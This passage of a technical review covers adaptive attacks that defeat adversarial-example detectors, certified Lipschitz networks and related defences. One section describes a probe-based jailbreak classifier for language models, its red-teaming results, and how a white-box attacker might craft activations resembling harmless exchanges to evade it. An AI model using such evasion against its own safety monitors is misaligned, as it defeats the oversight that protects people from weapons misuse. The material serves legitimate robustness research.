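The first term keeps the perturbation small, and ℓ falls as the network moves towards the attacker's chosen class. The last term reaches zero once the perturbed picture's density is at least that of the median training picture, which sets κ. On MNIST, this attack evaded the detector, but the average Euclidean length of the perturbation rose from 2.05 to 3.81, at which point people begin to notice it. On CIFAR-10, the attacker did not need to adapt, because in 80% of cases the nearest adversarial example already had a higher density than the original picture.

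Feinman and colleagues' other detector switches off random units in the network and rejects pictures whose predictions vary too much. On CIFAR-10, it caught 95% of attacks that weren't designed to evade it. Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack failed, with 60% of its examples still detected, because the loss varied too widely in scale for gradient descent to work well. An evaluator who stopped there could have concluded that the detector worked, but Carlini and Wagner's final attack fooled it on 98% of CIFAR-10 pictures, according to Roth and colleagues.

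Another detector was a second network trained on features from an inner layer of the classifier. It caught 99% of simple attacks on CIFAR-10, but only 81% of Carlini and Wagner's attacks that didn't take the detector into account, with a false alarm rate of 28%. An attacker who knew about the detector could evade it with perturbations about a third larger, which were still too small to see.

Keeping the detector secret helped little. On MNIST, an attacker with only 5% of the training data, none of it used by the defender, could build a substitute density detector and evade the real one with perturbations no larger than before.

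One of the traces was an artifact of the MNIST dataset. Attacked MNIST digits have unusual weight on the last principal components, the directions in pixel space along which the data vary least. Those components mainly describe the border pixels, which are almost always exactly zero in real digits but which attacks tend to change slightly. Carlini and Wagner found no such difference on CIFAR-10. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) lists their advice to later designers, which includes testing on more than MNIST and reporting both false and true positives.

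Ma and colleagues had tried an informed attack on local intrinsic dimension that penalised high values, but it never succeeded. Athalye and colleagues explained that the gradient describes how to move relative to the current nearest neighbours, while a successful attack may need to move among different ones. They avoided the problem by ignoring the detector and looking for high-confidence adversarial examples on the original network. At a budget of 0.015, about half the usual one, accuracy fell to 2%, and the detector accepted 97% of the attacked pictures, compared with 98% of unmodified ones. Ma and colleagues had said they did not intend the measure as a defence, but after this result it is unclear whether high dimension is a property of adversarial examples in general or only of those that certain attacks produce.

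### Copying the features of a natural picture

The Odds are Odd survived its designers' own informed attack fairly well, so Tramèr and colleagues looked at why that attack had failed. They split the shift for class i into two parts:

average over η of [ z_i(x + η) − z_y(x + η) ] + [ z_y(x) − z_i(x) ]

The first part is large when noise often changes the prediction, as it does near a class boundary. The second is large when the network is unusually confident. An attack that minimizes the perturbation ends too close to the boundary, as with the features at (3, 0) in the Mahalanobis example. PGD makes the network too confident, as with the features at (12, 0). Averaging PGD over noise reduces the first part but not the second.

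Their solution was to make the attacked picture imitate an ordinary one. They took a natural picture x_t from another class and used PGD to minimise

‖z(x′) − z(x_t)‖²

At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, this attack always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught only 17% of the attacked pictures. A version of the detector that used ten sources of noise and required more computation caught 10%. When Tramèr and colleagues also averaged the new objective over noise, the detection rate fell to 0%, below the false alarm rate.

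The same approach works in principle against any detector that uses only the features. Suppose the detector computes a statistic T(h(x)) and the attacker finds an x′ with h(x′) = h(x_t). Then T(h(x′)) = T(h(x_t)) for any T, so a detector that rejects x′ must also reject x_t, which is a false alarm. A useful detector accepts nearly all natural pictures, so the attacker has many targets to choose from. If T changes smoothly, a close match is enough. Each layer computes its values from the layer before, so matching the features at one layer also matches them at all later layers, including the logits.

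A more elaborate statistic therefore doesn't help if it uses the same features, but one that uses additional information can make the match harder. The noise test also uses the logits of noisy copies, which is why some attacks were still detectable after matching only the logits of x′. Using the early layers as well gives the attacker more values to match, much as layer voting gives the attacker more layers to fool.

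The argument also assumes that the attacker can reach the target's features within the budget. Tramèr and colleagues cite a 2019 result that this is hard on adversarially trained networks, so they expect logit matching to work poorly there. They left open how well the noise test would do on such a network. If it did well, much of its success would come from adversarial training, which limits how far the attacker can move the features.

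### Detecting at ε is like classifying at ε/2

Tramèr proved that one can turn a detector with robust error β at budget ε into an ordinary classifier whose robust error at ε/2 is at most β and whose clean error is no higher than the detector's. This holds for any measure of perturbation size that satisfies the triangle inequality, including the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms.

The classifier works as follows on a picture x̂, which may be an attacked copy of a clean picture x at a distance of up to ε/2:

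- If the detector accepts x̂, return the detector's label.
- If it rejects x̂, search all pictures within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and return that picture's label. If there is none, guess.

If the detector is robust on x, it accepts x, which lies within ε/2 of x̂, so the search always finds an accepted picture. Any picture it finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, and within that distance the detector never accepts a picture with a wrong label, so the returned label is correct. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a given number of wrong bits can correct about half as many.

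A similar construction in the other direction turns a classifier that is robust at ε/2 into a detector that is equally robust at ε. The detector rejects a picture if the classifier gives a different label to any picture within ε/2 of it. This lowers clean accuracy. A detector for 16/255 built from the leading CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench would reject or misclassify at least 26% of ordinary pictures.

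Nobody can run either construction exactly on a large network, because each must search every picture in a neighbourhood. The theorem therefore does not rule out a practical detector that is much better than any practical classifier. However, both constructions use a trained network and need no further data, and Tramèr points to evidence that data limits robustness more than computation does. Nobody knows how to use unlimited computation at test time to make a classifier much more robust. He concludes that a claim of 90% robust detection at 8/255 should be as surprising as a claim of 90% robust classification at 4/255.

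He applied this test to 14 published detectors. The table shows four of them alongside the best robust accuracy he could find for an ordinary classifier at half the budget.

| Detector | Dataset and budget | Claimed, with detection | Classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feinman and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 2.7 | at least 43% | 36% |
| Local intrinsic dimension | MNIST, ℓ2, 4.2 | at least 99% | 72% |
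| Mahalanobis distance | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 20/255 | at least 81% | 59% |
| The Odds are Odd | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | at least 66% | 79% |

The claims for 12 of the 14 implied a classifier far more robust than any known at the time, although none of the papers mentioned such a breakthrough. The Mahalanobis claim still looks implausible. It implies at least 81% robust accuracy at 10/255, while the current RobustBench leader has 73.71% at the smaller budget of 8/255. Another detector was claimed to work on MNIST with perturbations longer than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of a different class, so an attacker could often substitute the other digit.

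The test can show that a claim is implausible, but passing it does not confirm the claim. Under Roth and colleagues' informed attack on a seven-layer network, the detector had a 2.8% false alarm rate and missed 24.5% of attacks, and the network's clean error was 6.2%. These add up to 33.5% error, which matches the 66% accuracy in the table and is well within what a classifier can do at 4/255. The Odds are Odd therefore passes, although logit matching reduced its detection rate to zero on a wider network.

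Results for certified methods, whose robustness is mathematically proven, closely match the factor of two. In Tramèr's comparison, a certified classifier had 39% robust accuracy at 4/255, and a certified detector had 37% at 8/255. When both budgets were doubled, the classifier had 33% and the detector had 32%.

### Reading a language model's activations

Anthropic has built a similar detector into its language models' safeguards. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for blocking jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past those safeguards. It looks for requests and answers about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

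A language model processes text in small pieces called tokens, and its features at each token are its activations. A linear probe, like those that Fort and Lakshminarayanan fitted to image networks, takes the activations ψ_t from all layers at token t and computes

probability of harm = σ(w · ψ_t + b)

where σ is the S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. During training, Cunningham and colleagues average the probe's score over 16 tokens, so that a single odd token does not raise an alarm. They also give the most weight to the positions with the highest scores. The probe can then treat a harmless opening as harmless even if the conversation turns harmful later.

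The probe adds very little computation because it uses activations the model has already computed. For a model with 46 layers of 4,096 activations each, the estimate is about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

They first tested the probe alone on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming for jailbreaks. With the threshold set to refuse 0.1% of conversations in a public collection, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded. The probe did better than a very small separate classifier and almost as well as one built from Claude Haiku 4.5. Using fewer layers made the probe worse. But the attacks were a fixed set that nobody had adapted to the probe, so the result corresponds to Carlini and Wagner's unaware attacker.

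The probe's scores were less correlated with the separate classifiers' scores than those classifiers' scores were with each other, so combining the probe with a separate classifier worked better than using either alone. In the final system, the probe monitors every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a separate classifier. The system then uses a weighted average of the two scores to decide whether to flag the exchange for refusal. In a trial on real traffic from December 2025, the probe passed on about 5.5% of the traffic and the system flagged 0.05% for refusal. The system needed about an eighth of the computation of an earlier two-stage system without a probe.

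Red-teamers then attacked the combined system for an estimated 1,736 hours, making about 198,000 attempts. They found one serious vulnerability, meaning an attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions. No attack got the system to answer all eight with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

The system with the probe had the lowest vulnerability rate of the four tested, but red-teamers found only one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, which is too few to show that the probe improved robustness. The evidence for the saving in computation is much stronger. Red-teamers had found five vulnerabilities in 569,000 attempts on the two-stage system without a probe. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.7 on average, and one or none almost half the time. Even at the oldest system's rate, 13 in 695,000, they would produce one or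 none about 12% of the time. These estimates assume that all attempts are equally likely to succeed, and the test questions and rewards also changed between rounds. Experts working outside the reward programme did find jailbreaks that worked across the questions on the two-stage system, but they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

The red-teamers worked by sending prompts to the model, so the tests also provide little evidence about an attacker who can compute gradients through the probe. Someone with the weights could search for text that produces activations like those of a harmless exchange, much as Tramèr and colleagues matched logits. But that attacker would face a constraint that doesn't apply to image attacks, which only have to produce a wrong label. A jailbreak has to leave the model able to write a useful harmful answer, so the activations must still carry the relevant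 information in some form. The paper does not test whether a linear probe could find that information under such an attack.

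## Guaranteeing robustness from the margin

For a single picture, the inequality from the opening section can prove that no perturbation shorter than m/(√2·L) changes the decision, whereas a failed attack cannot rule out such a perturbation. This radius is called a certificate. Computing it takes one pass through the network and no attack, so masked gradients cannot inflate it.

A certificate guarantees that a decision is stable, but the decision may still be wrong. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly with a certified radius above some ε. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) writes this as the share of images whose margin m is greater than √2·L·ε, where L is the network's Lipschitz constant. To get high certified accuracy, a designer has to know L, keep it small and still get large margins.

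### Bounding sensitivity layer by layer

If one layer can lengthen the difference between two inputs by a factor of at most L₁, and the next by at most L₂, the two together can lengthen it by a factor of at most L₁·L₂. Multiplying the factors for all the layers gives an upper bound on L. For a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix W, the factor is the spectral norm of W, which is the largest factor by which W can lengthen any vector. Setting negative values to zero never lengthens a difference, so that step has a factor of 1.

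A network with two inputs, two logits and three layers is small enough to check by hand. Write diag(a, b) for a layer that multiplies the first value by a and the second by b, and set negative values to zero between layers:

W₁ = diag(2, ½), W₂ = diag(½, 2), W₃ = diag(2, 1)

Each layer has a spectral norm of 2, so the bound on L is 8. The input (1.5, 1) becomes (3, 0.5), then (1.5, 1), and finally the logits (3, 1). The margin is 2 and the certified radius is 2/(√2·8) = 0.18.

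This guarantee is correct, but the radius is much smaller than it needs to be. Together, the three layers multiply the first value by 2 and the second by 1, so the true L is 2 and the radius could be 0.71. The nearest point on the decision boundary is 0.89 away. The product of the norms is four times too large because W₂ shortens the direction that W₁ lengthens most. The product would be exact only if the output each layer lengthens most pointed in the direction that the next layer lengthens most. The error compounds with depth, so an overestimate of 10% per layer grows to a factor of 117 over fifty layers.

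### Layers that preserve length

An orthogonal matrix only rotates or reflects, so it preserves the length of every vector. Its spectral norm is 1, and because it stretches no direction more than another, there is no mismatch between layers. If the three layers above were orthogonal and produced the same boundary near this input, the margin would be only 1.26, but L would be 1. The certified radius would then be 1.26/√2 = 0.89, which is the full distance to the boundary.

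Networks whose layers all have a factor of at most 1 are called 1-Lipschitz. Brau and colleagues describe three ways to train them. The first, used by Parseval networks in 2017, adds the penalty ‖WᵀW − I‖². This penalty is zero when W is orthogonal, but it only pulls the weights close to orthogonal. Most later methods use the second way, which trains an unrestricted matrix θ and computes the weights from it with a formula that always gives a permitted matrix, such as the matrix exponential of θ − θᵀ. The third way starts with orthogonal weights and keeps them orthogonal at every update.

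Setting negative values to zero between layers erases the differences among them, which reduces the margin. Some designers therefore use the absolute value, whose slope is always 1 or −1.

### Putting the certificate into the logits

Lipschitz-margin training, which Tsuzuku and colleagues introduced in 2018, pushes the network towards margins that are large relative to L. During training it computes the bound L and changes the logit of every wrong class i to

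z_i + √2·c·L

where c is the radius the designer wants to certify. Take the cat's logits of 5, 3 and 1, with L = 10 and c = 0.1. The addition is 1.41, which gives 5, 4.41 and 2.41. The probability of "cat" falls from 87% to 61%, so training keeps working on a picture that an ordinary loss would mostly leave alone. Doubling all the logits would double L too, and the adjusted logits would keep the same order. A network therefore cannot turn an uncertified picture into a certified one by scaling, the loophole that undermined the class-separation losses.

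On the small network from the opening section, this training raised the median certified radius from 0.012 to 1.02, slightly larger than the 0.97 at which an attack typically fooled the ordinary network. The certificate also became much tighter, with the attack's perturbations a median of 1.72 times as long as the certified radius. A 16-layer network trained on house numbers did far worse, with a median radius of about 0.03. A modified version reached 0.08, but its clean accuracy fell to 86%.

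Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, keep a similar adjustment when the network is in use. They add one more logit, which stands for "reject". If the network predicts class j, and K_i bounds how fast the logit of class i can change, the extra logit is

z_reject = max over i ≠ j of [ z_i + (K_i + K_j)·ε ]

The reject logit is the highest value a rival logit could reach, relative to the predicted class, under the worst perturbation of length ε. Suppose every K_i is 5. For the cat picture at ε = 0.1, the reject logit is 3 + 1 = 4, which is below the cat logit of 5, so the network answers "cat" with a guarantee. At ε = 0.25, the reject logit is 5.5, so the network declines to answer.

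Training treats "reject" as a class that is never correct, so an ordinary cross-entropy loss penalises every picture that the network fails to classify correctly or fails to certify. Leino and colleagues reported 63% certified accuracy on MNIST at a radius of 1.58. They also proved that a network built for ε/2 never gives different answers to two inputs within ε of each other, unless it rejects one of them. Tramèr's conversion between classifiers and detectors has the same factor of two.

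### Enlarging the margin

In a 1-Lipschitz network, the Lipschitz constant L cannot exceed 1, whatever the weights are. Each extra unit of margin adds 0.71 to the certified radius, and the network can gain margin only by moving its decision boundary away from the image or by increasing its slope toward the limit of 1. This is why a margin loss helps here even though it failed in networks with unlimited sensitivity.

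The simplest such loss is the shortfall, max(0, √2·L·ε − m), which is zero once the picture has a certificate of radius ε. A smoother version subtracts an offset a from the true class's logit and divides all the logits by a temperature t:

t · CrossEntropy( softmax( (z − a·e_y)/t ), y )

where e_y is 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere. This closely resembles the loss of hypersphere embedding, but here the layers before it have bounded sensitivity.

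The temperature t determines which pictures most influence training. Suppose a 1-Lipschitz network gives the cat picture logits of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1, so its certified radius is 0.35. For a target radius of 36/255, or 0.14, the offset is 0.2. At t = 1, the adjusted probability of "cat" is only 44%, so training keeps enlarging a margin that is already sufficient. At t = 0.1, it is 95%, so training focuses on pictures that still lack a certificate. High temperatures therefore favour large radii but usually reduce clean accuracy.

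Last-layer normalisation is another way to get more from the same features. It gives each class's weight vector a length of 1 and requires only the layers before it to be 1-Lipschitz. The gap between logits y and i can then change by at most ‖w_y − w_i‖ per unit of perturbation, so the certified radius is

min over i of (z_y − z_i)/‖w_y − w_i‖

Tsuzuku and colleagues had already proved the general form of this bound. Suppose there are only two classes, whose unit weight vectors have a cosine of 0.6 and are therefore 0.89 apart. A margin of 0.5 then certifies a radius of 0.5/0.89 = 0.56. The general formula uses the spectral norm of the whole last layer, 1.26, and gives a radius of 0.5/(√2·1.26) = 0.28, which is half as large.

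### The best certified accuracies

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports the highest certified accuracies so far among Lipschitz-based networks. Each block of the network mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices, shifts some channels by one position to combine neighbouring pixels, and takes absolute values. The training updates keep the matrices orthogonal. The table compares LipNeXt with BRONet (Lai et al., 2025). All radii are in the Euclidean norm, and all four networks were trained with extra synthetic images.

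| Dataset and network | Clean | Radius 36/255 | Radius 72/255 | Radius 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, BRONet | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| CIFAR-10, LipNeXt | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-100, BRONet | 61.6% | 49.1% | 37.7% | 27.2% |
| CIFAR-100, LipNeXt | 63.6% | 55.2% | 39.2% | 28.3% |

The LipNeXt networks have 512 million weights and the BRONet networks 68 million, so size may explain much of the lead. At similar sizes and without synthetic images, LipNeXt led on CIFAR-10 by 0.6 points at the smallest radius and 3.4 at the largest.

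On ImageNet, a LipNeXt network with two billion weights reaches 41.2% certified accuracy at radius 36/255 and 57.0% clean accuracy. Hu and colleagues describe this as a gain of 3%, but BRONet with synthetic images had already reached 40.7% certified accuracy. A second LipNeXt network, trained for a radius of 1, reaches 22.4% certified and 41.0% clean accuracy, compared with 14.2% and 18.8% for an earlier Lipschitz network with far fewer weights.

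Randomised smoothing is an alternative to Lipschitz networks that classifies many copies of a picture with Gaussian noise added and takes a majority vote. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) describes these as the two leading approaches for the Euclidean norm. Smoothing works with any base classifier, but its guarantee holds only with high probability and requires many passes through the network. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) bases its certificate on clusters in the features of a pretrained network. It reports higher certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 than the methods in an older benchmark, at radii from 0.25 to 1. On ImageNet, the method still trails those that use diffusion models, but it runs 9 to 12 times faster.

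### Why 81.7% does not beat 73.71%

LipNeXt's 81.7% on CIFAR-10 is not directly comparable with the RobustBench leader's 73.71%, because the two results assume different attackers. LipNeXt's result covers perturbations with a Euclidean length of at most 36/255, or 0.14. The RobustBench result uses the usual ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, which allows a Euclidean length of up to 1.74, about twelve times as much. Neither set of perturbations contains the other, because the Euclidean attacker can change a single pixel value by the full 36/255, which exceeds the ℓ∞ limit.

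A Euclidean certificate implies an ℓ∞ certificate, but with a small radius. A perturbation of length 36/255, spread evenly over 3,072 pixel values, changes each by only 0.65/255. Even the median radius of 1.02 that Tsuzuku and colleagues certified corresponds to an ℓ∞ budget of 0.036. On the same small network, a method designed for the ℓ∞ norm that required more computation had certified a budget of 0.1 for more than 94% of pictures.

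Certified accuracy is a lower bound on true robust accuracy, while accuracy under attack is an upper bound. One of the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks in the section on MeanSparse has 84.97% accuracy under attack at a Euclidean budget of 0.5. LipNeXt has 55.8% certified accuracy at a smaller budget of 108/255, or about 0.42. The gap of 29 points probably arises partly because LipNeXt is robust on some pictures that it fails to certify, and partly because it is easier to fool.

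### What holds certified networks back

In principle, a network with limited sensitivity can still classify well. Leino and colleagues proved that if some network can certify a finite set of pictures using the sensitivity near each one, another network can certify the same pictures using a single bound on sensitivity for the whole input space. The output of the network they construct rises steadily with distance from the boundary, like the even change between class centres described earlier. They acknowledge that training may not find such a network.

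The restriction on the layers makes them much less flexible. Hu and colleagues proved that a convolution on a single channel preserves all distances only if it has exactly one non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1, so it can only shift the image and perhaps flip its sign. Standard attention, the central operation in modern language models, has no finite Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

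Larger networks recover some of the lost accuracy but need more data. Without synthetic data, quadrupling LipNeXt's size on CIFAR-10 raised clean accuracy from 81.5% to 85.0% but lowered certified accuracy at 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%. Networks can also trade accuracy at small radii for accuracy at large ones. AOL, a 2022 network trained with the temperature loss above, still has the highest certified accuracy at 108/255 (49.0%) among networks trained without synthetic data, but its clean accuracy is only 71.6%.

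Certification takes little compute compared with training. One pass through the ImageNet training set takes the largest LipNeXt network 17.8 minutes on a machine with eight H100 processors, compared with 10.5 minutes for a BRONet network with 86 million weights.

### Lower sensitivity without a proof

A designer can give up the guarantee and simply penalise sensitivity, which leaves the architecture free. Jakubovitz and Giryes (2018), in *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization*, use the Jacobian J, the table of derivatives of every logit with respect to every pixel value. After ordinary training, they train further with a penalty on ‖J‖, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. If the network were a straight-line function near the picture, fooling it would take a perturbation of length at least

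m/(√2·‖J‖)

This is not a certificate, because J describes the slope only at the picture itself. The network can be flat there and steep a short distance away. A gradient attack starts from that flat spot, so the penalty could also mask gradients.

Jakubovitz and Giryes tested it with DeepFool, which finds a small successful perturbation by repeatedly approximating the network with a linear function. The table gives the average length of these perturbations on CIFAR-10, as a percentage of the image's length.

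| Training | Clean | DeepFool perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.79% | 1.21% |
| Adversarial training | 88.88% | 1.23% |
| Jacobian penalty | 89.16% | 3.42% |
| Both | 88.49% | 6.03% |

Adversarial training had almost no effect in this comparison, whereas in the tests by Pang and colleagues it had made the smallest successful perturbations nearly ten times larger. The baseline here is therefore very weak. The other two attacks were a single gradient step and one that changes a few pixels at a time. None of the tests used PGD, and many of the earlier defences had looked robust against weak attacks like these.

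In their MNIST results, the margin also shrank along with the sensitivity. The penalty cut the average ‖J‖ by a factor of 4.4, from 0.14 to 0.0315, but DeepFool's perturbations became only 1.7 times longer. Smaller logits presumably account for most of the difference.

Spectral regularisation penalises the spectral norms of a network's layers. Tsuzuku and colleagues compared it with their own method, Lipschitz-margin training, on images of house numbers, using 100 steps of Carlini and Wagner's attack. Against perturbations of length 0.5, accuracy was 21.0% with ordinary weight decay, 20.4% with spectral regularisation, 17.9% with a Parseval network and 55.1% with Lipschitz-margin training, though the last had clean accuracy about two points lower. They point out that batch normalisation can cancel the penalty on the weights by rescaling the features, and that the other methods do nothing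 to enlarge the margin.

In 2024 Yang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan proposed a spectral penalty on only the layers up to the feature layer, for networks whose features will be reused for other tasks. Leaving out the last layer is reasonable, since scaling it changes the margin and the sensitivity by the same factor. But they designed the penalty to defend against black-box attacks, in which the attacker cannot see the weights.

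### TASER and the smooth margin

Kozyra and Reinert (2026), in *TASER*, argue that a penalty should depend on the direction of the change. Their method uses the score s(x), the direction in pixel space in which pictures become more typical of the training data fastest. A pretrained diffusion model estimates it. They measure the network's decision with a smooth version of the margin, with the sign reversed:

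f(x) = log Σ_{i≠y} e^(z_i) − z_y

For the cat's logits of 5, 3 and 1 this is −1.87, close to minus the ordinary margin of 2. Unlike the ordinary margin, it has no kinks where one rival overtakes another. For each picture, TASER computes

r(x) = Δf(x) + s(x)·∇f(x)

where Δf is the sum of the second derivatives of f, a measure of its curvature. The second term is large when the margin changes quickly along the score. Training penalises the variance of r across a batch. Kozyra and Reinert claim no guarantee of adversarial robustness, and the main purpose of the method is to handle changes in the data such as noise and different instruments.

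They also tested TASER on CIFAR-10 with an 18-layer network and ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 8/255. In the table, MART is a variant of adversarial training that gives extra weight to misclassified pictures, and AWP perturbs the network's weights during training. Each cell gives the result without TASER and then with it.

| Training | Clean | AutoAttack | SPSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77.9% → 70.9% | 0.0% → 10.6% | 6.0% → 27.9% |
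| PGD | 66.0% → 65.6% | 17.8% → 26.2% | 30.7% → 40.5% |
| TRADES | 67.1% → 65.6% | 18.9% → 27.7% | 35.8% → 40.2% |
| MART | 64.1% → 63.3% | 18.4% → 28.3% | 34.3% → 41.7% |
| TRADES + AWP | 67.9% → 68.9% | 27.3% → 29.9% | 40.8% → 42.5% |
| MART + AWP | 67.0% → 66.1% | 25.7% → 31.2% | 38.9% → 43.6% |
| TRADES, random crops and flips | 74.1% → 61.9% | 34.4% → 25.7% | 49.0% → 38.0% |

The first six rows come from training without data augmentation, the random cropping and flipping of pictures that nearly all image classifiers use. In the five adversarially trained cases, TASER raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 7.0 points on average. In the last row, where training included the usual augmentation, TASER lowered accuracy under AutoAttack by 8.7 points and clean accuracy by 12.2 points.

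Kozyra and Reinert suggest that the score model does not suit cropped and flipped pictures, though their experiment cannot confirm this. Another possibility is that TASER mainly reduces overfitting, which augmentation and AWP already do. That would fit the small gain of 2.6 points when TRADES already includes AWP. TASER's best result, 31.2%, is lower than the 34.4% of TRADES with ordinary augmentation, and Kanai and colleagues measured 49.9% for a TRADES network of the same depth.
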